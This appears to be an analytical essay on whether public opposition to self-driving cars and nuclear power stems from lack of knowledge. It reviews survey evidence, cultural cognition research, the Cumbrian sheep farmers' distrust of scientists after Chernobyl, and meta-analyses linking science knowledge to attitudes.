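One result suggests we shouldn't take these thresholds too literally. Half of the Koreans said they would accept a death rate of about one in 100,000 from human driving, but the actual rate was more than eight times that, and Koreans still drive. People evidently put up with risks they call unacceptable in a survey, at least when they are used to the risk and need to get to work.

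Liu, Wang and Vincent also ran an experiment in which they asked 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi with either a human driver or no driver, and said in both cases that it was as safe as the average human driver. On ten-point scales, students rated their fear at 6.3 for the self-driving taxi and 4.0 for the one with a human driver, and their trust at 5.4 and 6.4 respectively. Their experiment with 273 Korean students had similar results, and those students were also less willing to ride in the self-driving taxi.

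Lower trust, but not fear, seemed to explain why the students found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable. Fear helped explain why the Koreans were less willing to ride, and it mattered more than trust. The researchers then described a self-driving taxi to another 120 Koreans as five times as safe as a human driver. This group was about as willing to ride in it as the earlier group had been to ride with a human, but still felt more afraid of it.

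This result may be weaker evidence against the deficit model than it looks, because the students may not have believed the relevant fact the researchers gave them. The researchers asked how far the students trusted the car's "driving performance", and a student who suspected that the car drove worse than advertised would have given a low answer. That suspicion is a belief about the car, and if it's false, better evidence could correct it.

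Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that Americans also set a high standard for self-driving cars. In a national sample of 1,745 people, only 11 per cent would ride in one that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. Part of the reason may be that people think they drive better than average. The median respondent believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving highest demanded the safest cars.

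If this overconfidence causes the high standards, then correcting it should lower them. Shariff and his co-authors tested this with 1,925 people recruited online, telling half of them that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. On average, that half rated themselves safer than 61 per cent of drivers, while the rest rated themselves safer than 73 per cent. Those who were told also demanded less of human drivers, but their standard for self-driving cars did not change detectably.

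This result is a more serious problem for the deficit model than the surveys are, because the researchers corrected a false belief that seemed to be behind people's reluctance, and the reluctance remained. However, the belief was about the participants' own driving, and they learned nothing new about the cars.

A high safety standard can be rational. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the Science News article *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?* that self-driving cars should perhaps be ten times safer than the average human driver before regulators approve them. Road testing was then too limited to establish how safe the cars were, and simulations can't include events that nobody has thought of. A large margin allows for errors in the safety estimates.

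Waymo's record has since made the argument less hypothetical. Its rate of crashes with injuries is low enough to meet the injury standard of both the Koreans and the Chinese. If Americans have similar standards, those who reject Waymo's cars as too dangerous either don't know the record or don't believe it. They might still object if they did, like the woman at the party. But defenders of the deficit model can reasonably point out that they have been blaming opposition on people not knowing facts like these.

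### Values and group loyalty

According to the theory of cultural cognition, people's feelings about a technology come from their values, and they tend to form beliefs about danger that match the outlook of the groups they belong to. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, led much of the research. He and his colleagues place people on two scales. One runs from hierarchical to egalitarian and measures how far people think authority should follow social rank. The other runs from individualist to communitarian and measures how far they want society to limit individual choices for the common good.

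Hierarchical individualists tend to doubt environmental dangers because believing in them would justify restrictions on business. Egalitarian communitarians already suspect industry of causing inequality, so they find it easier to believe that industry is dangerous too.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, argue that it is sensible for individuals to form beliefs that fit those of their group. An oil refinery worker's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but if he tells his colleagues that he is worried about it, they may start avoiding him. When everyone reasons this way, though, society becomes worse at recognising real dangers.

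In January 2010, the team surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risks of climate change and nuclear power from 0 to 10 and responded to twelve statements about their values. They also answered eight science questions, several of which are on the Oxford scale, and fourteen maths problems. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Only 12 per cent correctly answered that the ball costs five cents. The researchers combined the science and maths answers into one score.

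If people follow their group because they can't follow the science, those with the highest scores should rely on their group least, and people with opposite values should agree more as their scores rise. The opposite happened. The regression results that Kahan and colleagues published imply these average ratings:

| Risk | Outlook | Low science and maths score | High science and maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
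| Climate change | Egalitarian communitarian | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Climate change | Hierarchical individualist | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Nuclear power | Egalitarian communitarian | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Nuclear power | Hierarchical individualist | 6.2 | 4.0 |

(A low or high score is one standard deviation below or above average. Each outlook is one standard deviation from the average on both value scales.)

The gap between the two outlooks grew from 4.7 to 5.7 points for climate change and from 1.5 to 2.6 points for nuclear power. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people with more scientific knowledge and skill are better at finding evidence for what their group believes and explaining away evidence against it.

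But the nuclear figures also support the deficit model, although the climate change figures count against it. People who scored higher on science literacy worried less about nuclear power, whatever their values. The score alone accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in worry about nuclear power, and the two value scales added another 6. For climate change, the score accounted for 1 per cent and values for nearly 30. However, the analysis did not adjust for sex or education, and men tend to worry less about nuclear power and to do better on these quizzes. The survey also measured general science literacy, not knowledge of reactors.

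In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff also reported that Americans with more education and science literacy were more divided along political or religious lines over climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research. They found little sign of this for nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Kahan's group, the Cultural Cognition Project, expects such exceptions. Its *Key Insight* stresses that many risks do not divide people by culture, and that education goes with greater division mainly over those that do. Applying the theory to self-driving vehicles therefore requires first showing that opinion about them follows cultural lines.

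The widening gap is better established than its explanation. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested whether people use their mathematical skill to defend their group. They showed people a table of numbers and described it either as a trial of a skin cream or as a study of a ban on carrying handguns. People who were good at maths usually read the skin cream table correctly. They read the gun table correctly mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the people who were best at maths were the most divided. But in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand looked for this effect in a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The gap in surveys may instead widen because informed people follow politics more closely and so know better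 what their side thinks.

### Trust as a shortcut

*Science Literacy or Value Predisposition?* (Ho, Leong and colleagues, 2019) describes the idea that people are "cognitive misers", who have limited time and resources and so rely on shortcuts such as trust to form opinions about controversial technologies. For example, a woman whose town is about to vote on a new reactor could spend her evenings for several months learning about cooling systems, but her vote almost certainly won't decide the result. Instead, she asks herself whether she trusts the safety regulator.

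Everyone forms some views on little information. Passengers don't study aerodynamics before boarding a plane, and a physicist who supports nuclear power probably hasn't inspected a reactor. This is sensible if the question doesn't justify more work and the shortcut is a good one. Judging a technology by whether its regulators seem trustworthy, for example, works if regulators who seem trustworthy usually are.

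Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich tested the idea in 2000. They asked people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazards, their trust in the authorities in charge and their own knowledge of each hazard. When people felt they knew little about a hazard, those with more trust saw smaller risks and larger benefits, but trust made no detectable difference when people felt well informed. The study had only 91 participants, and it measured how much people thought they knew, so some who felt well informed may have been overconfident. Still, the result suggests that people can use trust as a substitute for knowledge. Ho and colleagues' meta-analysis also found a strong link between trust and the benefits people see in nuclear energy.

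Siegrist and Cvetkovich's result is hard to reconcile with Kahan's. If people use shortcuts because they lack knowledge, they should need them less as they learn more. Kahan's team tested that prediction for cultural values and found that their influence grew. Both findings may be right, since relying on a regulator is different from siding with one's friends, and most hazards are less politically charged than climate change. But even if values and trust matter more than facts, that isn't enough to predict what will happen when people learn the facts.

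People also distrust institutions for different reasons. According to an essay in Boston Review, the public often accepts that scientists are competent but suspects that money or politics has compromised them. A woman who thinks a reactor's owners are bad engineers might change her mind when they explain the cooling system. But if she thinks they would hide a leak to protect their profits, a clever explanation won't reassure her and may make her more suspicious.

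### How defenders of the deficit model can reply

Defenders of the deficit model can claim some of this evidence. Unknown risk is partly defined by knowledge, since respondents rated hazards on one of Slovic's scales by whether the people exposed to them understand them. Someone who learns that scientists have studied radiation for more than a century might stop thinking of it as mysterious. But information can't change the fact that a technology is new, or that passengers don't control a driverless car.

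Even dread involves factual beliefs. The students and League members who thought nuclear power killed so few people in an ordinary year expected roughly a hundred times as many deaths in a disastrous one. Whether reactors can cause disasters on that scale, and how often, are questions for engineers and doctors. If the public's answers are wrong, some of its dread is based on a mistake, though it is unclear how much, because someone can know the worst case exactly and still dread it.

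Trust may also depend on what people know about an institution's record. Most of Bisconti's respondents did not know how closely the federal regulator monitors nuclear plants, and learning this might make some of them trust it more. This is a good defense of the deficit model, but it changes the model, because people who learned of an institution's bad record would trust it less, so more knowledge would not reliably increase acceptance.

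### What the psychological account predicts

Under both accounts, information sometimes changes minds, so an experiment in which it does can't show which account is right. Unlike the deficit model, the psychological account also predicts that people who hear and believe that a machine is as safe as a human will still prefer the human. The experiments by Liu, Wang and Vincent fit this prediction, provided the students believed what they read.

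The psychological account also predicts that the same information can move people in opposite directions, which would make a population average misleading. For this reason, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) objects to studies that use one coefficient to describe everyone. In Kahan's climate data, the overall link between science literacy and concern was close to zero, but concern rose slightly with the combined score among egalitarian communitarians and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists.

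Finally, acceptance should change when the people in charge change, even if the technology stays the same. Suppose two towns have identical reactors, and their residents have read the same leaflet and understood it equally well, but in one town the operator lied about a leak ten years ago. If trust matters, there should be more opposition in that town, and ignorance of the technology could not explain the difference. If researchers compared many such towns and found no difference, that would count heavily against the importance of trust.

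## The case that objections can be reasonable and acceptance is the wrong goal

Psychologists can explain why people reject a technology without deciding whether they are wrong to reject it. Some sociologists do take a side, denying the deficit model's claim that the favourable view is the correct one. They argue that people who disbelieve experts often have good reasons, which the experts have overlooked. They also argue that even a public with all the facts would still have to decide what it wanted, so officials shouldn't treat acceptance as the goal and look for ways to achieve it. The two arguments are independent, since people could be mistaken about every fact and still have the right to decide.

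The best-known evidence that disbelief can be reasonable comes from sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on more than fifty interviews to explain why the farmers stopped believing government scientists after the Chernobyl accident.

### A three-week ban

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. In early May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the air and onto the British uplands. Scientists and ministers said the effects would be negligible. On 13 May, the Ministry of Agriculture found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June, the ministry banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and North Wales from moving or slaughtering sheep, and said the ban would last three weeks. According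 to Anne Nisbet, a radiation protection scientist who later worked on ways to end the restrictions, they covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep nationally, a fifth of the country's flock (*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, 2026).

The forecast looked sensible, but it relied on a model based on clay soil. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels would drop below the limit in about a week if it ate no more caesium. The scientists assumed that it wouldn't, because caesium binds to clay and stays out of new grass. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays chemically mobile. The grass took it up through its roots, and the lambs kept eating it.

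In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. By September it had reduced the restricted area in Cumbria from about 500 farms to 150, but many of those stayed restricted for years. Nine were still restricted in 2007, according to grough's *chernobyl lamb ban still in force 21 years on* (2007), and the government lifted the last controls in June 2012.

The mistake cost the farmers money. A hill farm has little good valley grass, so it has to sell its lambs before the grass runs out. From August, farmers could sell contaminated lambs if they marked them with paint, but buyers paid very little for them. The scientists, still expecting the caesium to fall, advised farmers to wait. Farmers who waited ran short of grass and lost their compensation because they hadn't sold in time. Some lowland farmers bought marked lambs cheaply, kept them until the caesium had gone and sold them at a profit.

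An MP gave a longer forecast on the day of the ban, telling the House of Commons that the contamination might "continue for many years" (Hansard, 1986). By February 1988 the government had become more careful about applying findings from one soil to another, the sort of mistake its own scientists had made with clay. In a written answer, it dismissed a landowners' claim about caesium because the claim relied on a study of American silt, which is unlike upland peat (Hansard, 1988).

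### What the farmers knew

Other scientists knew how caesium behaves in peat, but nothing in Wynne's account suggests that the farmers did, so it would be misleading to retell this story as local wisdom defeating science. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had warned the government at the time, and that physical scientists dominated the official advice.

The farmers knew about sheep and grass. When officials told them to keep the lambs on the cleaner valley pasture, one answered that the sheep would turn the valley into a desert within days. Another remembered an official who expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep ate bought-in fodder such as straw, but the farmer had never heard of a sheep that would eat straw.

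They also criticised an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different concentrations on fenced plots of fell, put sheep on the plots and compared them with sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind a fence and spoil the results. According to Wynne, this happened and the scientists quietly abandoned the work. But he mentions in an endnote that the researchers published a paper in 1989 acknowledging the weight loss and suggesting that the bentonite might have caused it. Wynne objects that they ignored the fences, but he doesn't say whether fenced sheep on untreated ground also lost weight, which would help test his objection.

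### Sellafield and the source of the caesium

The worst-affected farms lay close to Sellafield, a large nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast. In 1957, when it was called Windscale, a reactor there caught fire and spread iodine and caesium over much the same hills. Farmers poured away contaminated milk for weeks, and the authorities kept much of what happened secret for decades. In the 1980s the operators, perhaps by accident, gave misleading figures on past discharges to an official inquiry into childhood leukaemia nearby. Prosecutors also took the operators to court for contaminating local beaches.

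When the farms with the most stubborn contamination turned out to form a crescent around Sellafield, many farmers suspected that the caesium came from there. The scientists had a good reply, based on the age of the caesium. Reactor fuel produces both caesium-137 and caesium-134, which decays much faster. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in Sellafield's older material. The scientists said that the caesium on the fells had the Chernobyl ratio.

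When interviewers asked sceptical farmers why they didn't believe this, many began talking about the 1957 fire. The interviewers thought at first that the farmers were changing the subject, then realised that this was their answer. Unable to check a ratio of isotopes themselves, the farmers were judging the people who reported it by their record. The authorities had been secretive about the fire. More recently, official scientists had announced that Chernobyl would have no effect, then that the restrictions would last three weeks, and had admitted neither mistake. When the farmers asked for measurements taken on the fells before 1986, the ministry sent them figures from after the accident, and later some from the coast.

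They were partly right. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Those who blamed Sellafield for all of it were wrong, but one farmer thought that there had been low-level fallout for years and that "Chernobyl has gone on top of it", which was closer to the truth than the official account. He also believed that steam from the cooling towers had carried radiation to the hills. Wynne says this wasn't unreasonable, since scientists know that low cloud can deposit radioactive material, but that doesn't show that the steam did so.

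Many farmers didn't voice such suspicions at public meetings or in interviews with journalists because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at the plant. Wynne thinks an attitude survey might have recorded these people as "don't knows", although they had thought about the question more than most.

### What the experts lacked

Wynne concludes that experts have deficits too. The scientists lacked knowledge of hill farming and failed to recognise how little they knew. The second failure did more damage, because people who know they are ignorant can ask questions, or at least express uncertainty in their estimates by saying "perhaps three weeks". Stilgoe similarly writes of new technologies, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, that institutions find it easier to imagine deficits in the public than to question their own commitments.

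Nisbet largely agrees, though she comes from the profession Wynne was criticising. She thinks officials gave false reassurances because they assumed lay people could not handle uncertainty. She also reports that farmers came to trust the scientists at a nearby research institute, who lived in the area and were open about what they didn't know, but still distrusted central government. If farmers had simply been hostile to science, they would have distrusted both.

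The biologist Lewis Wolpert was less impressed when he reviewed a book that included the Cumbrian study (*Woolly thinking in the field*, Times Higher Education, 1996). He accepted that the scientists had the wrong soil model and had ignored good advice, but asked whether this was "much more than a typical local authority conflict". He also complained that nobody had interviewed the scientists. Wynne's 1992 article does list scientists among the people his team interviewed, but it quotes farmers at length and scientists only through the farmers' stories, so readers never learn how the scientists would have defended the forecast.

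Durant (2008) objects that Wynne has replaced one gap between experts and the public with another, since he portrays the public as able to reflect on what it knows and experts as unable to. The objection has some merit. Wynne does say that scientists can be self-critical, but mostly when someone else criticises them first.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* observes that researchers have come to favour places where local people understood conditions better than experts. Places where local fears proved groundless make less interesting articles. The Cumbrian study therefore shows that distrust of experts can be reasonable, but not how often it is. The farmers also weren't rejecting nuclear power. They mostly stayed out of the argument in 1977, when a public inquiry considered a major expansion of Sellafield.

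Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, used the same case to separate expertise from political rights. By their reasoning, the farmers deserved a hearing about fenced sheep because they were experts on sheep, with or without formal qualifications. This doesn't make everyone an expert on isotopes, and Collins and Evans sometimes recommend less public involvement in technical questions. But people can also have a right to a say because a decision affects them, even if they know little about the science.

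### Awareness, acceptance, adoption

In *Rejecting acceptance*, Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen criticise the expectation that awareness of self-driving vehicles will lead to acceptance and then adoption. *Look no hands* (2019), an article published by the World Economic Forum, for example, gives "education and awareness" as the first step towards acceptance. Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022) report in *The politics of autonomous vehicles* that a senior European Union official told an expert group not to focus on whether automation was desirable or feasible, because the main objective was to increase public trust and acceptance.

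Stilgoe and Cohen object that this treats people only as users, who decide whether to get into a robotaxi, when they are also citizens with a say in whether robotaxis may use the street and on what terms. Research methods encourage this narrower view. Cohen, Stilgoe and colleagues (2020) point out in *A constructive role for social science in the development of automated vehicles* that many researchers use the Technology Acceptance Model, which predicts whether people will take up a technology from how useful and easy to use they find it. Researchers have traditionally used the model to study how employees respond to their employers' new systems. It has no obvious way to account for a cyclist who never intends to ride in a robotaxi.

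Their other objection is that nobody yet knows what the public is supposed to accept. A self-driving vehicle could be a private car that circles the block empty to avoid a parking charge, or a minibus for a village that has lost its bus service. Someone could sensibly want one and not the other. Raman and Mohr (2014), in *A social licence for science*, make a related distinction between seeking a licence from the public and winning its acceptance of a project whose aims are already fixed. They concede that winning acceptance may sometimes work, but doubt that it is legitimate.

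Stilgoe and Mladenović would rather ask who wins, who loses, who decides and who pays. San Franciscans have raised such questions. Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analysed 325 comments that residents had sent to a state regulator about robotaxis that charge fares. Many complained about danger or blocked traffic. Others worried about cameras, access for disabled passengers, taxi drivers' wages, public transport, or how the police could fine a car with no driver. We can't tell how common each objection is, because people who write to regulators are unusual and the software counted sentences by keywords, finding none about illegal driving although Nordhoff quotes several.

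Some of these questions now have partial answers. Stilgoe and Mladenović warned that some people might be worse off even if crashes fell overall, because American roads have become safer for drivers since 2000 but more dangerous for pedestrians. This was a fair worry in 2022, but Waymo's later record counts against it, at least for that company, because crashes that injure pedestrians fell even further than injury crashes in general. The effect on jobs is harder to assess. Robotaxi companies still need people to label data, help vehicles remotely and answer customers, so some work will move instead of disappearing, but a taxi driver is still worse off if the new job is in another city and pays less. Governments could also rewrite traffic rules and rebuild junctions to suit the vehicles, perhaps at the expense of pedestrians.

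### Consent to tests on public roads

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. Engineers have to decide how readily such a vehicle should react to things that may not be hazards. If it brakes for every plastic bag, few people will want to ride in it, but if it ignores possible hazards, it may fail to stop for a person. Uber's staff made that choice, and Herzberg bore the risk without having agreed to it.

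Critics of road testing compare it with medical research. Doctors who test a drug normally need each participant's informed consent. A company that tests vehicles on public roads is also running an experiment that could injure people, so it seems to need consent too. Passengers can give it, but as *Mutual Benefit* (2024) acknowledges, no company could obtain it from everyone its vehicles might meet.

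Taken strictly, the argument would rule out a teenager's first driving lesson, since nobody asks pedestrians for permission, and it would keep every new kind of vehicle off the road, since any passer-by could veto it. *Mutual Benefit* avoids this problem by drawing on the American rules for research in emergency medicine, which allow research even though patients are often unable to consent, but don't assume that everyone agrees to it. On the roads, approval by public authorities can largely take the place of individual consent. Companies should also share their data, so that the public gets some of the benefit in return for the risk. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) would apply a similar principle to the vehicle's own decisions, which should take into account how vulnerable each road user is and whether they consented to the risk.

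The objection that self-driving car companies are experimenting on people is more plausible, but it supports openness and public approval and wouldn't justify a ban. It also becomes weaker as evidence accumulates. Waymo, with its long published record, can answer it better than a new company that publishes nothing.

People can also disagree about which authority can consent for everyone. In September 2026, San Diego's city council asked for more control over robotaxis (*City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, 2026). Driverless taxis had been in the news for getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). People who think a state regulator has consented on their behalf will see the problem differently from people who think only their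 city can.

### The cost of waiting

If a technology is safer than what it replaces, more people die while it is delayed. At Waymo's published rates, replacing ten million miles of human driving with its vehicles would prevent about 31 injury crashes, including about two that cause serious injury or death. Nobody can identify the people those crashes would have hurt, so they can't speak at a public hearing. The same argument applies to a town that turns down a reactor and keeps burning coal. Even Nordhoff, who thinks resistance often reflects legitimate concerns, worries that it could threaten road safety by keeping self-driving vehicles off the streets.

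Defenders of the democratic position point out that the estimate assumes robotaxis replace human driving mile for mile. The benefit is smaller if passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, or if the cars spend hours driving around empty. Crash figures also leave out any harm a robotaxi does by delaying an ambulance. These are good points, and researchers can check them.

Defenders can also say that a city could prevent crashes without robotaxis, by lowering its speed limits or running better buses. This is true, but a city that keeps robotaxis out and changes nothing else will go on having the crashes it has now.

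Their best reply is that setting conditions is different from refusing. A city can require companies to publish their data, pay for any damage and keep their cars clear of fire engines, and none of this has to take long. The harm caused by delay is therefore a strong argument against keeping safer vehicles out, but a much weaker one against conditions like these. But some conditions are expensive. A robotaxi that has to carry a paid human monitor loses much of its commercial purpose.

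### Disputes about facts and disputes about aims

To find out what kind of objection someone has, it helps to imagine that they learn they are wrong about the facts. A cyclist who opposes robotaxis because she thinks they hit more cyclists than human drivers do would then have no reason to object. A taxi driver who learned that robotaxis never crash would be more worried about his job. Many objections are a mixture:

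| Objection | What evidence could settle | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis are dangerous | How often they injure people, compared with human drivers | How much safer they should be, and who may bear the remaining risk |
| Nobody asked us | How much risk the tests add | Who can consent for everyone on a street |
| Drivers will lose their jobs | How many, and what they earn afterwards | What the rest of society owes them |
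| They will take over the streets | Whether they add traffic or block ambulances | What the streets are for |

Distrust of an operator is partly a dispute about facts too, though not about facts of physics or engineering.

People can also reject something while agreeing that it works. In 1997, British scientists discussed alternatives to the sheep restrictions with farmers and other interested groups. One was to give the sheep capsules of Prussian blue, a pigment that stops the gut from absorbing caesium. Nisbet reports that the groups rejected many of the options, partly to protect upland lamb's image as an organic product. More information about caesium would not have answered that objection.

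A recent dispute in Minneapolis could be about facts or aims. The city council passed an ordinance that would have required a person in every self-driving vehicle, but the mayor vetoed it, and in October 2026 the council failed to override the veto, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026). MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reports that supporters of the rules plan to try again. At the time of a public hearing in September, the council was considering a requirement for paid, licensed drivers as monitors, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). Waymo's record without anyone at the wheel is good evidence that its vehicles don't need a monitor to prevent crashes, but that record is irrelevant if the purpose is to keep drivers in paid work.

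## Do people who know more support science and nuclear power more?

People can test the deficit model's second claim, that those who know less are more hostile, even if they disagree about who should decide on a reactor. Surveys find a slight link in that direction for science in general. The evidence on nuclear power is less consistent, and two large reviews disagree about whether people who know more support it more or less.

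### More definite opinions

In *The Relationship between Knowledge and Attitudes in the Public Understanding of Science in Britain*, Evans and Durant (1995) used a national British sample of more than 2,000 people to test the claim that people who know more about science support it more. Many efforts to improve public understanding already relied on this claim, but few researchers had checked it. People who understood more science were slightly more favourable to science in general, but less favourable than other people to morally contentious research, such as work on human embryos.

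Evans and Durant thought it was more important that people who knew more gave more consistent answers and distinguished more sharply between kinds of research. Most people's answers were not very consistent, and their view of science in general did not predict their view of any particular field well. So knowledge may make people's opinions more definite without making them much more favourable, and opponents who learn more might only become more consistent in their opposition.

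### 193 surveys in 40 countries

A single survey can mislead because its sample or questions may be unusual, so Allum and colleagues gathered 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. They analysed the original answers from every survey in the same way, estimating how attitudes varied with quiz scores among people of the same age, sex and education. They chose this over averaging published results because journals prefer striking findings, which tends to make such averages too high. Many surveys covered several subjects, so the analysis produced 499 standardised coefficients.

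The average was 0.08. In case they had missed surveys that found no link, the researchers added 200 invented results of exactly zero. The average fell to 0.05, which they could still distinguish from zero. The link was no weaker or stronger in later years, it varied little between countries, and national income made no detectable difference to it. This counts against a theory, proposed by Martin Bauer and others, that knowledge goes with enthusiasm for science while a country is industrialising, but less so once it is rich and people take science for granted.

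The subject made much more difference. The surveys used two kinds of quiz, one on general science and one on biology and genetics. Adding up the coefficients in Allum and colleagues' model gives these estimates:

| Attitude to | Link with general science quiz | Link with biology quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | No data |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
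| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

(In the general science column, the estimates for nuclear power and genetic medicine differ from 0.14 by no more than chance could explain.)

General science knowledge barely predicted whether people approved of genetically modified food, but biology knowledge predicted it a little better. Allum and colleagues took this as a sign that knowledge of the specific field matters most. They may be right, but their own figures give the idea mixed support. Biology quiz scores improved predictions even more for attitudes to environmental science, which the quiz did not cover, and they admitted that this was strange.

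The nuclear estimate concerns only science literacy, because none of the surveys had a quiz on reactors or radiation. Also, the example nuclear question that Allum and colleagues give is about how dangerous power stations are, which measures risk perception. Someone might call nuclear power stations "somewhat dangerous" and still want the government to build them.

### How big is 0.14?

Squaring a standardised coefficient gives roughly the share of the variation in attitudes associated with knowledge. For science in general, that share is about 2 per cent (0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196). The other 98 per cent reflects everything else that makes people's answers differ, including their values, experiences and mistakes in filling in the survey. The exact share for knowledge is slightly smaller, because well-informed people also tend to be well educated and the analysis attributes part of the overlap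 to education. For nuclear power, the share is a little over 1 per cent.

Among 1,000 people whose knowledge and attitudes both follow a bell curve, about 272 of the 500 who know more than average would also be more favourable than average, compared with about 228 of the 500 who know less. Guessing from quiz scores whether people are more or less favourable than average would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

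A small coefficient can still matter in a vote. If a country raised everyone's knowledge by one standard deviation, the average person would know as much as someone who now outscores 84 per cent of the population. If knowledge causes approval and opinion had been evenly split, a coefficient of 0.14 means this would raise support from 50 to about 56 per cent, enough to settle a close referendum. But six percentage points is a small gain for that much learning, and no leaflet or advertising campaign could teach people so much.

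Defenders of the deficit model can fairly object that crude quizzes understate the link between knowledge and support. If the quizzes missed half of it, the true coefficient would be 0.28, and knowledge would account for about 8 per cent of the variation. Adjusting for education may lower the estimate a little more, because years of schooling reflect some of the knowledge that a short quiz misses. The unadjusted figure from Kahan's American survey was similar, at 9 per cent for worry about nuclear power. The United States was also the one country where Allum and colleagues found a clearly stronger link than their model predicted. Even with these larger figures, knowledge doesn't account for most of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ignorance is the main cause of rejection.

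### Almost everywhere in the world

Nearly all the surveys in that analysis came from rich or middle-income countries. Some of the same researchers later used a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024). People who knew more about science had more positive attitudes to it in every country except Morocco. In the 124 countries with enough data to adjust for age, sex, income, schooling and national conditions, the standardised coefficient for knowledge was 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14.

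The agreement is impressive, but the measure of knowledge is weak. Nobody had designed the survey to test science literacy, as Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge, so they had to make do with three questions:

- whether studying diseases is part of science;
- how well the respondent understood a definition of "science" and "scientists" that the interviewer had just read out;
- whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine.

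The question about the definition measures how much people think they know, and people can have heard of vaccines without understanding how they work. Average scores ranged from 69 per cent in Hungary to 1 per cent in Vietnam, Cambodia and Pakistan. Such wide gaps suggest that the scores also reflect differences in translation, or in how readily people claim to understand something.

The link between knowledge and support for science may also come partly from a habit of saying yes. To score well on knowledge, respondents had to answer "yes", "a lot" and "yes". To count as favourable to science, they mostly had to say "yes" as well, for instance when asked whether science would improve life for the next generation. Someone who likes to give agreeable answers would therefore look both knowledgeable and enthusiastic. Sturgis and colleagues also tried asking whether poetry is part of science,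 the only knowledge question to which the right answer was "no", but dropped it because the answers did not fit with the rest. A habit of saying yes would explain that, though people may have had other reasons for answering the question oddly.

The older quizzes avoid much of this problem because they include false statements, which people who habitually agree would get wrong. These quizzes produced a similar coefficient, so the small positive link between knowledge and attitudes to science in general is probably real. The worldwide survey had no questions about nuclear power.

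### Two reviews of nuclear power

Ho and colleagues combined 34 studies of attitudes to nuclear energy, with 32,938 participants in Europe, North America and East Asia. They found that people who knew more accepted nuclear energy less. The correlation was −0.16, about as strong as the positive correlation Allum and colleagues found for science in general.

However, few of the 34 studies address any one question. The interval in the last column is the range of average correlations reasonably compatible with the results.

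| What went with acceptance | Studies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing benefits | 7 | 0.48 | 0.05 to 0.72 |
| Seeing high costs | 4 | −0.45 | −0.76 to 0.03 |
| Being male | 13 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Seeing risks | 16 | −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.09 |
| Knowledge | 6 | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.02 |
| Trust | 9 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

(The article prints the interval for costs as 0.76 to 0.03, which cannot contain −0.45, so a minus sign has probably gone missing.)

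The result for knowledge comes from only six studies, whose findings varied widely. Ho and colleagues estimate that 96 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average therefore depends heavily on which studies happen to exist, and one more that found a clearly positive link could leave its direction in doubt. Earlier in the article, Ho and colleagues say that previous research had consistently found a positive link between knowledge and acceptance, and cite two studies, both in their collection. The other studies must have pulled the average down, but the article gives only the average, so readers can't see which ones did or why.

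Ho and colleagues suggest that the negative correlation comes from mixing different kinds of knowledge. Most of the studies measured general science knowledge, not knowledge of nuclear power. That would explain a correlation near zero, but not a negative one. Allum and colleagues also relied on general science quizzes and found a positive correlation.

The lack of statistical adjustment does not explain the difference either. Allum and colleagues compared people of the same sex, age and education, while Ho and colleagues mostly combined unadjusted correlations. But men tend to score higher on both knowledge and acceptance, so ignoring sex should make the link between them look more positive.

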